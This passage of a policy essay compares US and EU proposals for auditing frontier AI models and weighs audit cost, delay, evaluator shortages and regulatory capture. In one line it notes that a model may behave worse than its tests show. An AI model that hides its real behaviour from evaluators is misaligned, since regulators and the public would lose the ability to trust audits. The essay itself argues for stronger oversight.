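| EU rules and Code of Practice | Yes, mostly unpublished | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | The Commission can request it |
| California, SB 53 | Published | Not required | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published | Not required | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Published | Licensed private verifiers | Unredacted materials |
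| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Government evaluators | Evaluators inside the company |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Not its main tool | Department of Energy | Code, data and weights on request |

All of these include some form of risk assessment by the developer, the government or both. The federal bills are unlikely to pass in their present form because they lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what the Democrats' AI legislation will look like.

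In the meantime, the federal government relies on promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

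### Cost, delay and capture

There is a case for stronger access even if interpretability works imperfectly, because a model may behave worse than its tests show, attackers already use white-box methods, and a company that controls all the evidence can leave out the worst of it, as Cruise did. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) compares AI with medicines, whose makers must run trials under the FDA's rules, and finds no equivalent safeguard for AI. Access to training records and internal test results would probably help most for the least effort, because auditors can use them without new science.

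The cost of audits is a weak objection, at least for the largest companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applies its strictest checks only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An audit programme costing $20 million a year would be about 0.6 per cent of such a company's AI spending. Delay could be far more expensive. Amuse on X warns that if only a few firms qualify as assessors, the wait for an appointment could have the effect of a ban.

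Lawmakers can limit the delay with a deadline, but testing may not be finished in time. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, before the most powerful models are released. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that under this plan a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to finish the tests. Recruiting that staff will be difficult. Hatheway writes that most of the people who can evaluate such models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

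The shortage of outside experts also makes regulatory capture more likely, in which regulated companies shape the rules or the regulator in their own interest. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's proposal reflects real safety concerns but would also favour large, well-funded companies over cheaper Chinese rivals. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That rule would forbid outright bribes, but evaluators would still depend on repeat business, as New York's auditors of hiring software do. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal watchdog report every year on whether assessors remain independent, which might expose the problem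 but would not remove the incentive.

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five leading developers, the government could test their models itself, faster and more independently than a new industry of assessors. Government evaluators would not depend on the companies for work, but they would answer to politicians. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic, and the US government later forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company in a dispute with the government has some reason to worry about officials who hold its models' parameters. Having private and government teams test the same model would reduce both dangers, but it would cost more and more people could leak information.

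As a much easier measure, Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors state what access they had and what methods they used. This would not require any of the accord's signatories to reveal a secret. Without this information, a reader of the signatories' first audits could not tell whether the auditor had searched the model with gradients, sent it a few thousand prompts or only read the company's own reports.
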